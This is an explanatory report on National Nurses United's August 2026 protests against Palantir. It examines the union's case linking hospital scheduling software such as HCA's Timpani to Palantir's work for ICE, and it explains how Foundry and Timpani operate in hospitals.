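# Why nurses protesting in August 2026 linked Palantir's hospital work to its surveillance and government contracts

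## The protests of 27 August 2026 and who was involved

On Thursday 27 August 2026, members of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, rallied in eight cities against Palantir, a software company whose customers include hospitals, the armed forces and the federal agency that deports immigrants. The nurses and their supporters stood in the road to stop traffic, held banners reading "Purge Palantir" and set out baby shoes on the asphalt. The union's press release afterwards, *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand 'Palantir Out!'*, reported that "hundreds" of nurses took part across Palo Alto and Los Angeles in California, Chicago, Washington, Portland in Maine, Asheville in North Carolina, Austin in Texas, and New Orleans. Before the protests, in *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, the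 union had described them as its largest coordinated national action against the company so far.

### The union, the company and the agencies

NNU has more than 225,000 members. Its affiliates include the California Nurses Association, the New York State Nurses Association and organizations in Michigan, Minnesota and the District of Columbia. Its president, Jamie Brown, is a registered nurse. The union represents nurses at some of the hospitals that use Palantir's products, so some of its members have workplace as well as political objections to the company.

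Palantir was founded in 2003. Vorkul, in *Palantir is really toxic*, names the billionaire Peter Thiel as its founder and lists the military, the intelligence services and immigration enforcement among its American customers. Palantir's software combines records from a customer's separate databases so that staff can search and analyse them together. A hospital might use it to match nurses to shifts, and an enforcement agency might use it to find an address. What the software does depends on the data each customer loads and the application that runs on it.

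Of Palantir's hospital customers, the nurses talk most about HCA Healthcare (HCA), the country's largest for-profit hospital chain. HCA owns Mission Hospital in Asheville, operates the St. David's hospitals in Central Texas, and developed the nurse-scheduling tool Timpani with Palantir.

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is the federal agency that arrests, detains and deports immigrants. Its agents use a Palantir application, ELITE, to find people they may arrest. The union's statements often mention ICE together with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that polices the border.

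Medicaid is the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, run by the states and partly funded by the federal government. It became an issue in a protest about software because federal officials gave ICE data on people enrolled in it, and ICE shared data with Palantir.

### The demand and the places the nurses took it to

NNU demanded that "hospitals and elected officials immediately cut ties with artificial intelligence giant Palantir". At the top of its advance release, the union printed a shorter and broader version, "Palantir out of our hospitals and out of our society". The choice of protest sites followed the broader version, as some sites were linked to Palantir by a direct contract while others had a looser connection.

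In Asheville, the local news site 828newsNOW announced a noon gathering in Pack Square Park and said the nurses were particularly concerned about HCA, which owns the city's Mission Hospital. The protesters went on to block Broadway Street, in the middle of downtown, according to Cardinal & Pine's *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC's Mission Hospital* (2026), a story by Daniel Walton of the Asheville Citizen Times. Rebecca Speas, a nurse in the hospital's cardiac unit, told Walton that she and her colleagues were distressed by Palantir's work for ICE and the armed forces. She also discussed Timpani, the scheduling software in HCA's hospitals. Nancy Lindell, a spokesperson for Mission Health, HCA's local hospital system, responded that the union "inaccurately describes" Timpani and that Mission does not currently use it. The nurses had heard that it was not in their hospital yet, and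 part of Speas's aim was to keep it out.

Nurses in Portland had already been arguing with their employer for weeks. They want MaineHealth, which runs Maine Medical Center, to cancel its contract with Palantir. In *MaineHealth management refuses to cut ties with Palantir*, National Nurses United (NNU) accused the hospital of refusing, in a letter of 13 July, to address the concerns of nurses and the community. The union called a press conference and rally for 23 July, exactly five weeks before the August protest. The day before the rally, MaineHealth (2026) said it uses a Palantir product on behalf of patients whose insurers have denied them coverage, which is a different use from scheduling nurses. The state's trade union federation backed the nurses in *Tell MaineHealth to End Its Contract with Palantir* (O'Brien), which describes the July event. By late August NNU was still complaining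 that MaineHealth would not disclose the extent of its dealings with the company.

Chicago's nurses rallied at 70 West Madison Street, the building of the Cook County Pension Fund, which invests in Palantir. Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago nurses plan downtown protest against Palantir*, published on the eve of the rally, gave the location and the union's figure of $28 million for the fund's Palantir holdings. The fund matters to nurses at the county's public hospital because it holds their retirement money.

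Medicare4All's *Join union nurses' Palantir Out Day of Action in Washington D.C* listed a meeting point at 950 Wisconsin Avenue NW at 11:45 and a rally at 12:15 at the corner of M and Thomas Jefferson streets. It didn't explain the choice of corner. The most likely reason is a nearby Palantir office, since Action Network's *DC – Defund Palantir Protest* lists a protest that other activists had called for a Saturday 23 August, apparently on the same street.

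The nurses who protested in Palo Alto believed that Palantir had its headquarters there. Cathy Kennedy, a president of NNU and of its California affiliate, told the broadcaster Sonali Kolhatkar in *Why Are Nurses Protesting AI Surveillance Company Palantir* that two buses had come from Sacramento to the city "where the headquarters of Palantir is", and that nurses from Oakland and San Francisco had joined them. Palantir had moved from Palo Alto to Denver in 2020, and in 2026 it announced on X that it was moving to Miami. The company gave Florida's lower taxes and friendliness to business as the main reasons. Reta, in *Protests follow Palantir into South Florida*, also cited protests and legislative challenges in Colorado. Reta found the company in temporary premises near Aventura Mall, north of Miami, where dozens of people had already demonstrated. It had not settled on a permanent site.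 The headquarters was therefore in the Miami area in August 2026, and the nurses held no protest there.

The union's releases name Los Angeles and New Orleans but give no site in either city. In New Orleans, NNU could call on the more than 600 nurses it represents at University Medical Center, who had held a five-day strike over short-staffing and stalled bargaining, as reported in People's World's *New Orleans nurses end strike over short-staffing and bargaining issues*.

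### The exchange outside 8VC

The Austin nurses and their supporters marched down South Congress Avenue to the offices of 8VC, a venture capital firm. The union's formal demand did not apply to 8VC because the firm runs no hospital and holds no public office. KWBU's *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against AI firm Palantir's role* (2026), a report by the Austin station KUT News, gives the fullest account of what happened there.

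Monica Gonzalez, a member of the union, explained the choice. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder and managing partner of 8VC, also co-founded Palantir in 2003, according to the firm's website. Gonzalez also said that HCA uses Timpani to staff wards and assign patients and sometimes leaves nurses short-handed. "Those should be human decisions," she said. Greg Casar, the Democratic member of Congress for Austin, urged the crowd to keep protesting and spoke of an "AI oligarchy". Protesters put stickers and posters reading "Palantir Out!" on the front of the building, one of them shaped like a bandage.

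After the speeches, Jake Medwell, another co-founder of 8VC, came out of the office and said, "If you're going to protest, you should do your research, right?" Medwell added that the protesters ought to know that 8VC "has nothing to do with Palantir", except that one of the partners "happened to start it years ago".

Gonzalez and Medwell agreed that Lonsdale helped to start Palantir and differed only over whether that makes 8VC a fair target. Medwell's exception is a large one, since Lonsdale is a managing partner at 8VC. But Gonzalez's case rested on an event 23 years old. Evidence that 8VC or Lonsdale still held Palantir shares, or had a say in how the company is run, would have made it much stronger, and Gonzalez offered none in KUT's report. HCA's St. David's hospitals, in the same part of Texas, were a more direct target, because Gonzalez's complaint was about HCA's software. 8VC represented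 the wealth and connections around Palantir, which was Casar's theme, but it had little to do with how nurses are scheduled.

### Streets, crowds and baby shoes

NNU described the day as civil disobedience and reported that its members stopped traffic in all eight cities. Reporters saw this happen in three of them. *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the blockade of West Madison Street in Chicago lasted about 15 minutes. The one in Asheville lasted "several minutes". The union mentioned no arrests in its account of the day.

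| City | Site | Blocked street | Crowd, and who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto | NNU names only the city | National Nurses United | Two buses from Sacramento, plus Bay Area nurses and allies (Kennedy, to Kolhatkar) |
| Los Angeles | NNU names only the city | National Nurses United | Part of the union's total |
| Chicago | Cook County Pension Fund, 70 W. Madison St. | West Madison Street, about 15 minutes (Harrison) | Part of the union's total |
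| Washington | M and Thomas Jefferson streets (as planned) | National Nurses United | Part of the union's total |
| Portland | NNU names only the city | National Nurses United | Part of the union's total |
| Asheville | Pack Square Park (as planned), then Broadway Street | Broadway Street, several minutes (Cardinal & Pine) | "A group of protesters" (Cardinal & Pine) |
| Austin | Offices of 8VC, South Congress Avenue | Lanes of South Congress Avenue (KWBU) | "Dozens" (KWBU) |
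| New Orleans | NNU names only the city | National Nurses United | Part of the union's total |
| All eight | | | "Hundreds" of nurses, plus patients and allies (National Nurses United) |

The union's total is plausible. A few dozen people in each of eight cities, consistent with what KUT's reporter saw in Austin, would make several hundred. That is a small share of the union's 225,000 members, since even a thousand nurses would be less than half of one per cent. But a few dozen people with banners can close a city street for a quarter of an hour, and the organisers had designed the day more to produce photographs than to draw large crowds.

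As their central prop, the nurses in each city placed 50 pairs of baby shoes in the road, one pair for every ten of the roughly 500 babies whom, by the union's count, the federal government had detained since Donald Trump's second term began. Near the shoes they displayed enlarged copies of notes that detained children had written. Some public descriptions of the shoes were less precise. Speas told the Citizen Times that they represented "hundreds of babies", and KUT's reporter took them to represent children in general whom ICE had taken.

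The nurses also carried large red umbrellas painted with eyes, which the union meant as a sign that nurses were watching Palantir. In Palo Alto, Kennedy said, nurses brought huge Band-Aids with slogans against the company. The chants in Austin, Chicago and Asheville named ICE, war and Palantir but not hospitals. In Austin and Chicago the wording was "No ICE, no war, no Palantir", and in Asheville the same three items came in a different order.

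### How the press described the day

Local news organisations mostly focused on health care. The headline in Asheville was about "AI software" at Mission Hospital, and the one in Austin was about Palantir's role in health care. WAMU, Washington's public radio station, focused on medical privacy. Its report, *D.C. area nurses join nationwide protests over sharing of health data* (2026), opened with the nurses' argument that Palantir's technology helps ICE use Medicaid records to track down immigrants. To support this, WAMU cited court filings showing that ICE shared Medicaid data with Palantir even after a federal judge had limited what immigration officials could receive.

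The union, by contrast, led with detention. It cited "ICE kidnappings and imprisonment" in the subheading of its release after the protests, and discussed the hospital software only after statements from five allied organisations. Jamie Brown's statements before and after the protests both began with immigration enforcement, first the "terror and violence" of ICE and CBP, then the babies and children in federal custody. Hospitals short of money came second in each. The union also changed at least one figure without explanation. Before the protests it wrote that federal cuts threatened the health coverage of "tens of thousands of people", and afterwards it wrote "millions".

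The labour press stayed closest to the union. Harrison, writing in *People's World* with Lenny Lamkin, attended the rally, and their article is the most detailed account of the Chicago protest. It covers the length of the blockade, the speakers, and a nurse with 15 years at Cook County Hospital who wanted pension money kept out of war. The article also quotes that nurse, whom Harrison calls Elizabeth, warning about executives "rushing to use untested and unregulated technology" in place of clinical judgement. The whole sentence matches one in NNU's advance release almost word for word. Perhaps Elizabeth read it out or had learnt it, or perhaps an editor attributed it to the wrong speaker. Either way, it is a union talking point and not independent testimony about what the software did on Elizabeth's ward.

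UE (2026), the publication of a smaller union whose members joined the rallies in Washington and Chicago, reversed the order of the grievances, giving hospital scheduling as the reason for the demonstrations and bringing in immigration enforcement later. It quoted NNU's release at length for the details and included no reply from Palantir or any hospital. Alvarez (2026) gave the nurses more room to speak for themselves in *'Purge Palantir!'*, a podcast with one nurse each from Portland, Chicago and Kansas City. Kansas City was not among the eight cities where nurses stopped traffic that day, so the campaign evidently reached beyond them.

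The other side responded only where local reporters sought a reply. Fox 32 Chicago asked Palantir for comment before the protest but had not received one when it published, and its report credits NNU as the only source. The Citizen Times got a response from Mission Health, and KUT got one from 8VC when Medwell walked out of the door. Neither story includes a comment from Palantir. The Citizen Times added an editor's note disclosing that its parent company, USA TODAY Co., is also a Palantir partner and uses its customers' data with Palantir to automate the shopping links in some of its stories.

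## The union's reasons for choosing Palantir

The nurses made their case against Palantir in speeches, press releases and interviews from February to August 2026, stressing different parts of it in different cities. They never set it out as a single argument, but their statements together amount to five premises.

1. Palantir's software is in hospitals and makes staffing worse. Rebecca Speas, the cardiac nurse in Asheville, told the reporter whose story Cardinal & Pine carried that Timpani often recommends "a skeleton crew" for a shift and ignores nurses' specialised training.
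2. Palantir helps ICE to find people, partly by using health data. Jamie Brown, the union's president, described patients and neighbours "living in fear of immigration raids enabled by Palantir". In the same release National Nurses United blamed ELITE's use of improperly obtained Medicaid records.
3. Hospitals will not say how they protect the data of patients and staff. Janel Crowley, a nurse on the board of the Maine State Nurses Association, complained on May Day of MaineHealth's "secret contract". Crowley told Bangor Daily News (2026) that the hospital group had refused to explain how it uses patient information.
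4. Paying Palantir supports its other work, while the government takes public money away from care. Meg Sinclair, a Portland nurse, said in July that MaineHealth's nurses and patients "refuse to enable Palantir", in a release from National Nurses United. Brown made the point about money, asking for public resources to go to working people and not to billionaires.
5. A nurse's duty to patients extends beyond the hospital. Blaine Walke, an endoscopy nurse at an HCA hospital in San Jose, said that nurses who see injustice must point it out "as a matter of our personal and professional responsibility". The statement comes from National Nurses United's *Nurses, community allies to highlight connection between ICE violence and Palantir*.

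The union concluded that hospitals, public bodies and politicians should have no dealings with the company.

Later sections test the first four premises. This section covers the claim about a nurse's duty because it connects the others. Without it, the union would have two separate complaints: one about rotas, which a hospital could settle by changing how it uses the software, and one about deportation, which nurses would be making simply as citizens.

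The premises also fit some hospitals better than others. HCA developed a scheduling tool with Palantir, so the staffing complaint clearly applies there. MaineHealth says its Palantir tool only compares insurers' refusals to pay with the insurers' own policies, so that staff can contest the refusals. In their releases, the Portland nurses did not claim that the tool affected their shifts. The case against MaineHealth therefore has to be made without the first premise.

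### How the campaign began

NNU opposed software in hospitals well before it opposed Palantir. In April 2024 hundreds of its members demonstrated in San Francisco outside Kaiser Permanente, a hospital and insurance group. One disputed system was Advance Alert, which analyses patients' data every hour and, by Kaiser's estimate, saves 500 lives a year. 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals* reports the union's argument that algorithms often miss signs a nurse would notice, such as the smell of a patient's breath. Nurses also expected hospitals to use automation to assign each nurse more patients. Kaiser replied that its AI tools do not make medical decisions.

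The union demanded a say in the use of such tools that day. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, then a co-president of its California affiliate, wanted workers and unions to help develop them and to decide whether and how hospitals use them. The union did not ask Kaiser to drop a supplier.

The dispute with Kaiser has continued alongside the Palantir campaign. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026) describes an AI tool that rated nurses' empathy and tone on advice calls. Kaiser tested it from the summer of 2024 until November, while nurses petitioned against it. Kaiser nurses struck for a day over AI in March 2026, and in July their union was opening contract talks for 25,000 of them. The Markup also reports a 2024 NNU survey of more than 2,000 nurses. Half said their employer used algorithms to analyse health records, and two-thirds had at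 some point disagreed with a computer's prediction. A union's survey on a subject it campaigns about probably over-represents unhappy nurses, but this one does show that concern about clinical judgement was well established before Palantir became the target.

HCA and Palantir began working together in January 2023, and by that summer HCA was aiming to have the scheduling system in 40 hospitals by March 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. NNU's national campaign against Palantir came three years after the partnership began, so the scheduling software alone is unlikely to have prompted it.

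The immediate causes came in January 2026. On 23 January, after the House of Representatives passed bills with $10 billion for the Department of Homeland Security, the union called on Congress to abolish ICE. Hours later, agents of Customs and Border Protection, ICE's sister agency, shot dead Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse at a veterans' hospital in Minneapolis who had been observing immigration agents at work. The union therefore already opposed ICE before Pretti was killed, according to the order of events in *Nurses Forge Alliances to Protect Patients from Trump's Immigration Crackdown*, a Truthout article reprinted by People's Tribune. After his death, NNU members held dozens of vigils across the country in a week.

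During the same days, the press reported that ICE used a Palantir tool that drew on Medicaid data. Fortune (2026) wrote on 26 January that the backlash threatened Palantir's reputation and business. By then, a colleague of the nurses had died, and the nurses blamed ICE for the crackdown. Palantir supplied ICE and also worked with the nurses' employers.

They linked these issues on 5 February at "ICE Kills, Palantir Profits", a candlelight vigil in Palo Alto near Palantir's offices. Walke, whose hospital belongs to HCA, said that justice for Pretti began with drawing attention to everyone "enabling and profiting from this cruelty". Hannah Drummond, an Asheville nurse and union organiser, made the same connection when she spoke to The Intercept about Pretti's death and then said she wanted nothing to do with Palantir "in my hospital".

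Neither nurse offered evidence that Palantir's software played any part in the shooting. ELITE helps agents find people they may arrest, and Pretti was a bystander. The union argued that Palantir helps run the whole enforcement operation, and that Pretti died during it. That makes the company a supplier to the operation, a much weaker charge than Walke's statement that Palantir has "blood on their hands".

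### When staffing led and when ICE led

After the vigil, the campaign shifted between targeting politicians and hospital companies, and the union changed what it emphasized. The table compares the union's releases for the events from February to August.

| Date in 2026 | Place and target | What the union put first | What it wrote about hospital software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Palo Alto, near Palantir's offices | Killings by immigration agents | Timpani causes bad schedules, after the passage on ICE |
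| 12 March | Portland, Senator Susan Collins's office | Political donations and ICE | MaineHealth has a contract, at the very end |
| 18 April | Nashville, the Frist Gala | Staffing at HCA | Timpani takes decisions away from local managers |
| 1 May | Portland, MaineHealth | The contract and its secrecy | No staffing claim |
| 15 July | Chicago, Senator Dick Durbin's home | Political donations and killings by ICE | Nothing |
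| 23 July | Portland, MaineHealth | MaineHealth's refusal, and a killing by immigration agents in Maine | The insurance tool, with no staffing claim |
| 27 August | Eight cities | Detained children and ICE | Timpani worsens short-staffing, near the end |

Staffing was the main reason given at only one of the seven protests, held in Nashville outside a gala named for the family behind HCA. National Nurses United's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026) shows why staffing came first there. Nurses had protested against HCA at the gala for years over cuts to staff and services, and in 2026 they added Palantir to their complaints. Valerie Jean, who works at an HCA hospital in Florida, said nurses could not stand by while managers "use A.I. to justify further staffing cuts". She wanted HCA to hire more nurses, which it could afford after a profit of $6.8 billion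 in 2025. The union also cited Palantir's work for ICE and the armed forces, but as secondary reasons.

The union said less about Palantir's hospital work when it pressed politicians to return the company's donations. National Nurses United's *Nurses, constituents demand Collins return donations from Palantir, ICE’s top tech contractor* discusses hospitals in three sentences at the end. National Nurses United's *Nurses, constituents demand Sen. Durbin return donations from Palantir* does not discuss them, although one of the nurses at the protest, Brenda Langford, works for Cook County's public health system. Langford called the company a threat to privacy, democracy and the Constitution.

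The May Day event in Portland targeted MaineHealth, a hospital group, so its target makes it harder to explain why the nurses raised Palantir's other work. National Nurses United's *Registered nurses, allies to demand Maine Health cancel contract with Palantir Technologies* covers the contract's secrecy, deportations, Israel's use of Palantir and the company's political manifesto, but doesn't mention nurses' workload. The nurses protested nearly three months before MaineHealth explained what the tool was for, when they had no staffing complaint to make.

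The union's emphasis therefore depended on what it could plausibly accuse each target of, and did not shift steadily from hospital software to immigration. Its petitions vary in a similar way. National Nurses United's *Take action* asks hospital chiefs to drop Palantir and accuses HCA and Cone Health, an affiliate of Kaiser, of using it to automate "unsafe staffing". *Tell HCA*, the union's letter to the chain's chief executive, describes HCA's hospitals as a "testing ground" for Timpani. Another petition, also headed *Take action*, asks hospitals, politicians and the government to cut ties and gives only ICE, war, Gaza and cuts to health funding as reasons.

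The releases also reuse much of the same text, which probably explains an odd figure in National Nurses United's announcement of the August protests. In March, the union wrote that federal cuts threatened the health coverage of "tens of thousands of Mainers". The same phrase appeared in the July release about Durbin, a senator from Illinois. The protest announcement changed "Mainers" to "people", and so gave one state's figure for the whole country.

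### Why Palantir and not Epic

Epic Systems sells the electronic record system that American hospitals use most, and hospitals use the patient records in it to make predictions. If the union were worried only about privacy and the replacement of clinical judgement, Epic would be at least as good a target as Palantir. So would the suppliers of Kaiser's discharge and note-taking tools, which affect far more NNU members than Timpani does.

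Sonali Kolhatkar asked Cathy Kennedy why the nurses had picked Palantir. According to Kolhatkar's transcript, Kennedy began, "everyone trusts a nurse", and went on to say that the company had no place in government, hospitals or communities. That answer explains why nurses make good messengers but not why they picked this company. Sinclair, the Portland nurse, came closer to an answer in July, saying there was no reason to think another company, without what Sinclair called Palantir's record of "murder and terrorism", "couldn't provide the same services".

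If another supplier could do the same work acceptably, the objection is to Palantir's other customers and not to what its product does in the hospital. That objection fits Portland, where the product contests insurance denials. It fits Asheville and Austin poorly, because a scheduling tool from a company nurses don't object to could recommend the same minimal staffing. Gonzalez's complaint in Austin, that people should make staffing decisions, would still fully apply. HCA could meet the demand to drop Palantir without improving staffing.

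The number of hospitals that use Palantir does not fully explain the union's choice either. In April the union said a Palantir executive had claimed that the company's software managed 21% of American hospital beds by August 2024. In its August releases, the union stated as fact that Palantir manages more than a fifth of beds. "Manages" could mean anything from assigning patients to beds to supplying a dashboard. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by two of the campaign's allies, Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, lists different uses at different hospitals: predicting demand for beds at Cleveland Clinic, detecting sepsis at Lifepoint Health and discharging patients faster at Nebraska Medicine.

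On 30 September, members of the California affiliate left their convention in San Francisco and marched to ICE's building on Sansome Street. Gutierrez Vo put the crowd at 1,500. Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026) found that many of the marchers were unsure whether their hospitals used Palantir's software, but feared that most soon would. Jennifer Lloyd, one of those who did describe faults in the software, said it often puts patients in infection rooms they do not need. Lloyd works for Adventist Health, which the allies' factsheet does not list as a customer, though its compilers call their list incomplete. Most of these nurses wanted to keep Palantir out of their hospitals, much as Speas wanted to keep Timpani out of Mission Hospital.

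Palantir stands out for its work for ICE and the armed forces and its willingness to defend that work publicly. But Amazon and Microsoft also sell cloud computing to both hospitals and federal immigration agencies, and nurses have not blocked streets over either company. The best argument for the union's choice is that Palantir is more directly involved in the harm, because it built and runs ELITE, an application for finding people to arrest, while a cloud company rents out computers for every purpose. That is a real difference of degree, but to rely on it the union must show that ELITE does what the nurses say it does.

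The union also had practical reasons. A hospital would need years to replace its record system but could drop a scheduling or billing tool much sooner, so managers could actually grant the demand. Groups that had little else in common with a nurses' union also disliked Palantir. Olivia DiNucci of the peace group CodePink spoke in August of Palantir "crystallizing a common enemy". A common enemy helps draw a crowd but can also lead to exaggeration. The union's invitation to the Washington rally, on Medicare4All, called Palantir the corporation that "makes all other evils possible", but federal agents were detaining families long before ELITE existed.

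### How far a nurse's duty extends

Cliff Willmeng, an emergency nurse in Minneapolis, gave the legal basis for the fifth premise in the Truthout article that People's Tribune reprinted. He said that most states' nursing practice acts, the laws that license nurses, require nurses to advocate for their patients.

The duty is strongest at the bedside, where a nurse's reasons to object don't depend on a theory of corporate complicity. When immigration agents bring a detainee to hospital, nurses may have to argue for the patient to be unshackled or to speak privately with the care team. Nurses in Minneapolis faced such situations in the winter of 2025–26, and Willmeng said that they could turn a care provider into "something like an accomplice".

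Fear of arrest can also keep patients away from hospital. Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee warn that undocumented people who avoid care endanger themselves and public health. They give no figure for how many do so because of data-sharing, but the reasoning is sound, since nurses cannot treat an infection in someone who stays at home. Anything that makes patients afraid to give a hospital their address is therefore a clinical problem as well as a political one. Before an earlier march on Collins's office, Emily Wilder, an intensive-care nurse in Portland, summed up the professional attitude as "We don't care how you got here". Andy O'Brien described that march in *Nurses March on Susan Collins Office, Demand Vote Against ICE Funding*.

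The legal duty is much weaker toward the children in detention whose shoes the nurses laid out in August, and toward civilians in Gaza, because they are not these nurses' patients. After Pretti's death, Mary Turner, another NNU president, extended the duty to people who aren't patients by promising that nurses would protect people "at the bedside" and "in the streets". That is an honourable moral commitment, but a practice act does not impose it on a nurse who disagrees.

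A duty to advocate for patients also doesn't specify what nurses should ask for. In Minneapolis and New England, hospital workers pressed for policies on how staff should deal with agents, ran training on patients' rights and set up networks to alert people when agents entered a building. These measures protect the patients in their care. Cancelling a software contract protects those patients only if the contract exposes their data or if the hospital's money affects what Palantir does for ICE.

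Ending a contract could also hurt patients. MaineHealth says its tool has helped overturn wrongful denials of coverage for thousands of them, so a nurse who puts patients first has to consider the loss of that help. Sinclair answered that another company could do the job, which would solve this problem if true, but Sinclair named no such company. The fifth premise gives nurses good reason to speak up about Palantir, but it is not enough by itself to show that a hospital should end a contract.

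### The objections about motive and remit

NNU stands to gain from a dispute over staffing. Its affiliate represents more than 10,000 nurses at 19 of HCA's 186 hospitals. A tool that lets managers run a shift with fewer nurses weakens those members' position, while hiring more nurses would add members. Bad publicity about Palantir can also help the union when it bargains with HCA, Palantir's customer.

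Jean replied that nurses know from research and experience what safe staffing requires. This only partly answers the objection, because the nurses with that experience also have an interest in the outcome. Their testimony about Timpani still counts because they work the shifts, but it needs checking against staffing records. HCA, which also has an interest, gives the opposite account in Cardinal & Pine's story, saying that its nurses helped create Timpani and that the tool does not make scheduling decisions by itself.

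Self-interest explains the rest of the campaign poorly. NNU has no contract to win from a senator or a venture capital firm. At MaineHealth it is attacking a tool that does not schedule its members, and at Kaiser, where it has the most at stake in bargaining, the AI it opposes is not Palantir's. If NNU wanted only leverage over HCA, it would have led with staffing in more than one of seven releases.

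Senator Collins's side suspected an electoral motive. The union backed Graham Platner, a Democrat seeking Collins's seat, and a spokesperson for the senator called the March protest a "political stunt". Sun Journal (2026) reported that only "a handful" of union members and activists were there. It also reported that the Collins campaign said two Democratic senators who had endorsed Platner had received money linked to Palantir too. The suspicion is reasonable about the March protest, but the coalition behind it was targeting members of both parties, and in July the nurses went to the home of Durbin, a Democrat who had received much less Palantir-linked money.

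Other critics might accept that the nurses are sincere but still say that a union should stick to pay, shifts and safety. One of the nurses on Alvarez's podcast answered that "Nurses are advocates first". Andrew Gesler, the Portland nurse who spoke on May Day, described being a healer as a "mission in life" that Palantir obstructs. Events at work support the nurses' case better than these statements do. Shiori Konda, a nurse in Minneapolis, told Truthout that some immigrant colleagues were afraid to come to work because ICE had detained people right outside the hospital.

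In August 2026 immigration authorities detained a MaineHealth nurse, reportedly at Logan Airport in Boston. MaineHealth (2026) said that it checks all its staff's right to work, that it was supporting the nurse's lawyers, and that it had asked the state's members of Congress for information. It had refused, however, to discuss its Palantir contract with the union. Whether or not Palantir's software played a part in the case, the detention of a colleague is a workplace matter.

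The war in Gaza is less directly connected to hospital work, and a union that campaigns on it may be speaking for members who disagree. Natasha Kaur, a Kaiser nurse at the September march, told Gazetteer SF that most of the nurses she knows want Palantir out. A ballot of the union's 225,000 members would be better evidence of their views than a leading protester's account of the nurses she knows.

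## What Palantir's software does in hospitals

The union's complaint about staffing concerns only one application, Timpani, at one company, HCA. Palantir's other hospital customers use its software to find beds, send bills or contest an insurer's refusal to pay, and some of them do not use it to schedule nurses. The underlying platform, Foundry, is much the same in each case, but the applications differ, as do the people who can overrule them.

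### What Foundry joins and what staff see

A hospital keeps its information in many systems, such as one for diagnoses and doctors' notes, another for nurses' shifts and licences, and a third for bills. Palantir's Foundry draws on all of them and links the records that concern the same patient, bed or nurse. According to Forbes' *Palantir Is Rapidly Increasing Its Presence In Healthcare* (2025), one such product would combine clinical, operational, financial, workforce and third-party data. Palantir says hospitals without a system like this use spreadsheets or pen and paper instead.

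Staff see only the application on top. Cleveland Clinic's version, the Virtual Command Center, shows and forecasts free beds, incoming patients, staffing and operating-room time for a hospital whose main campus admits, moves or discharges thousands of people a day. Cleveland Clinic's *How AI Assists With Staffing, Scheduling and Once-Tedious Tasks* explains that nurse managers can also see who is on the schedule, who has called off and who is floating in from another unit. If the software forecasts at noon that a ward will be two nurses short by evening, the manager can ask another ward for help and move a nurse.

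Tampa General Hospital has used Foundry since 2021 and later added AIP, Palantir's product for building AI features on top of it. The hospital planned to "encode its clinical expertise into eligibility and prioritization decisions", so that the application would recommend which patients should go where, and in what order. A nurse who disagreed with the software would then be questioning a clinical recommendation, not just a forecast.

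Palantir developed its hospital software at these two institutions. CNBC reported that in the summer of 2021 the company gave four employees a few weeks to make something useful. Peggy Duggan, Tampa General's chief medical officer, told CNBC that a tool outside the staff's normal workflow "just sits on the shelf". Palantir has had this problem in England. According to reporting cited by Popular Democracy and American Friends Service Committee, fewer than a quarter of the country's 215 hospital trusts were actively using its platform at the end of 2024, partly because trusts found it less useful than what they already had.

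By May 2025, Palantir was offering hospitals help with capacity, billing, research, staffing, analytics and clinical care, according to its *AI for Hospitals* (2025), a set of slides for a symposium in Texas. The company listed nurse scheduling and staffing among the uses that paid off fastest. In its sales text, Palantir said that manual methods "increase nursing labor costs" and promised that hospitals could see more patients for less money. Nurses who suspect that the software is meant to save money on nursing can cite this text as evidence. But it does not prove that the software leads to thinner staffing on wards, because a hospital can cut labour costs by using less overtime and fewer agency staff, without giving each nurse more patients.

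Jeremy David, one of the heads of Palantir's hospital business, described the aim differently in the Becker's Hospital Review article *Palantir poised for big healthcare expansion*: "If you treat nurses and patients like widgets, you're going to lose."

Rayus Radiology, a large chain of imaging centres, began to receive complaints in 2026 about a scheduling tool that runs on Foundry. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026), internal documents seen by the magazine Wired described requests attached to the wrong patient's profile, tests that did not match the doctor's order, and invented personal details. A Rayus spokesperson said "the broad characterizations" did not fairly reflect the company's safeguards. These faults are weak evidence about Timpani, which schedules nurses rather than patients.

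### How Timpani produces a schedule

HCA Healthcare says Timpani uses a "rules-based logic algorithm", while the American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care* calls it "AI-driven". HCA's description is more informative. A rules-based scheduler searches for the combination of shifts that best satisfies rules people have written. If it keeps scheduling too few nurses on Sundays, the likely reasons are that someone set the required number low or gave other rules more weight, or that the hospital had too few nurses available.

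A schedule goes through roughly these steps, going by HCA's descriptions and those of its executives.

1. The system forecasts how many patients a unit will have. Nobody can set this number, since a hospital cannot control demand, as Mangesh Patil, HCA's analytics chief, noted in Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*.
2. HCA's rules turn the forecast into a number of nurses for each shift, with some mix of experience and licences. People choose these rules, and they can make a shift lean before any nurse's name is on it.
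3. Nurses enter their requests, usually by phone. They can ask for particular shifts, time for training, or days off, which HCA nurses call "red days". Each nurse also has a profile of the roles they can perform.
4. The schedule generator takes in thousands of these inputs, tries millions of combinations and drafts the best schedule it can find.
5. A manager reviews the draft and can object to it.
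6. The hospital posts the shifts. Nurses can then ask to swap shifts or pick up extra ones, and a manager approves or refuses.

HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) describes most of this process but doesn't give the ratio of patients to nurses, the most important number for the union's argument. Ben Spears, who leads the product's development, says in the article that a schedule "perfect for everyone is impossible". If a unit needs five nurses on a Sunday night and only three are willing to work, the hospital has to deny someone's request, whether a computer or a manager draws up the schedule.

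HCA and the nurses disagree most about the manager's review. The company says the manager is in charge. Chesaney Leach, who directs medical and surgical services at an HCA hospital in Tennessee, promised staff worried about machine errors that she would check the schedules herself. Managers can also add, remove and change shifts, according to *Timpani Manager*, HCA Healthcare's listing for the managers' phone app.

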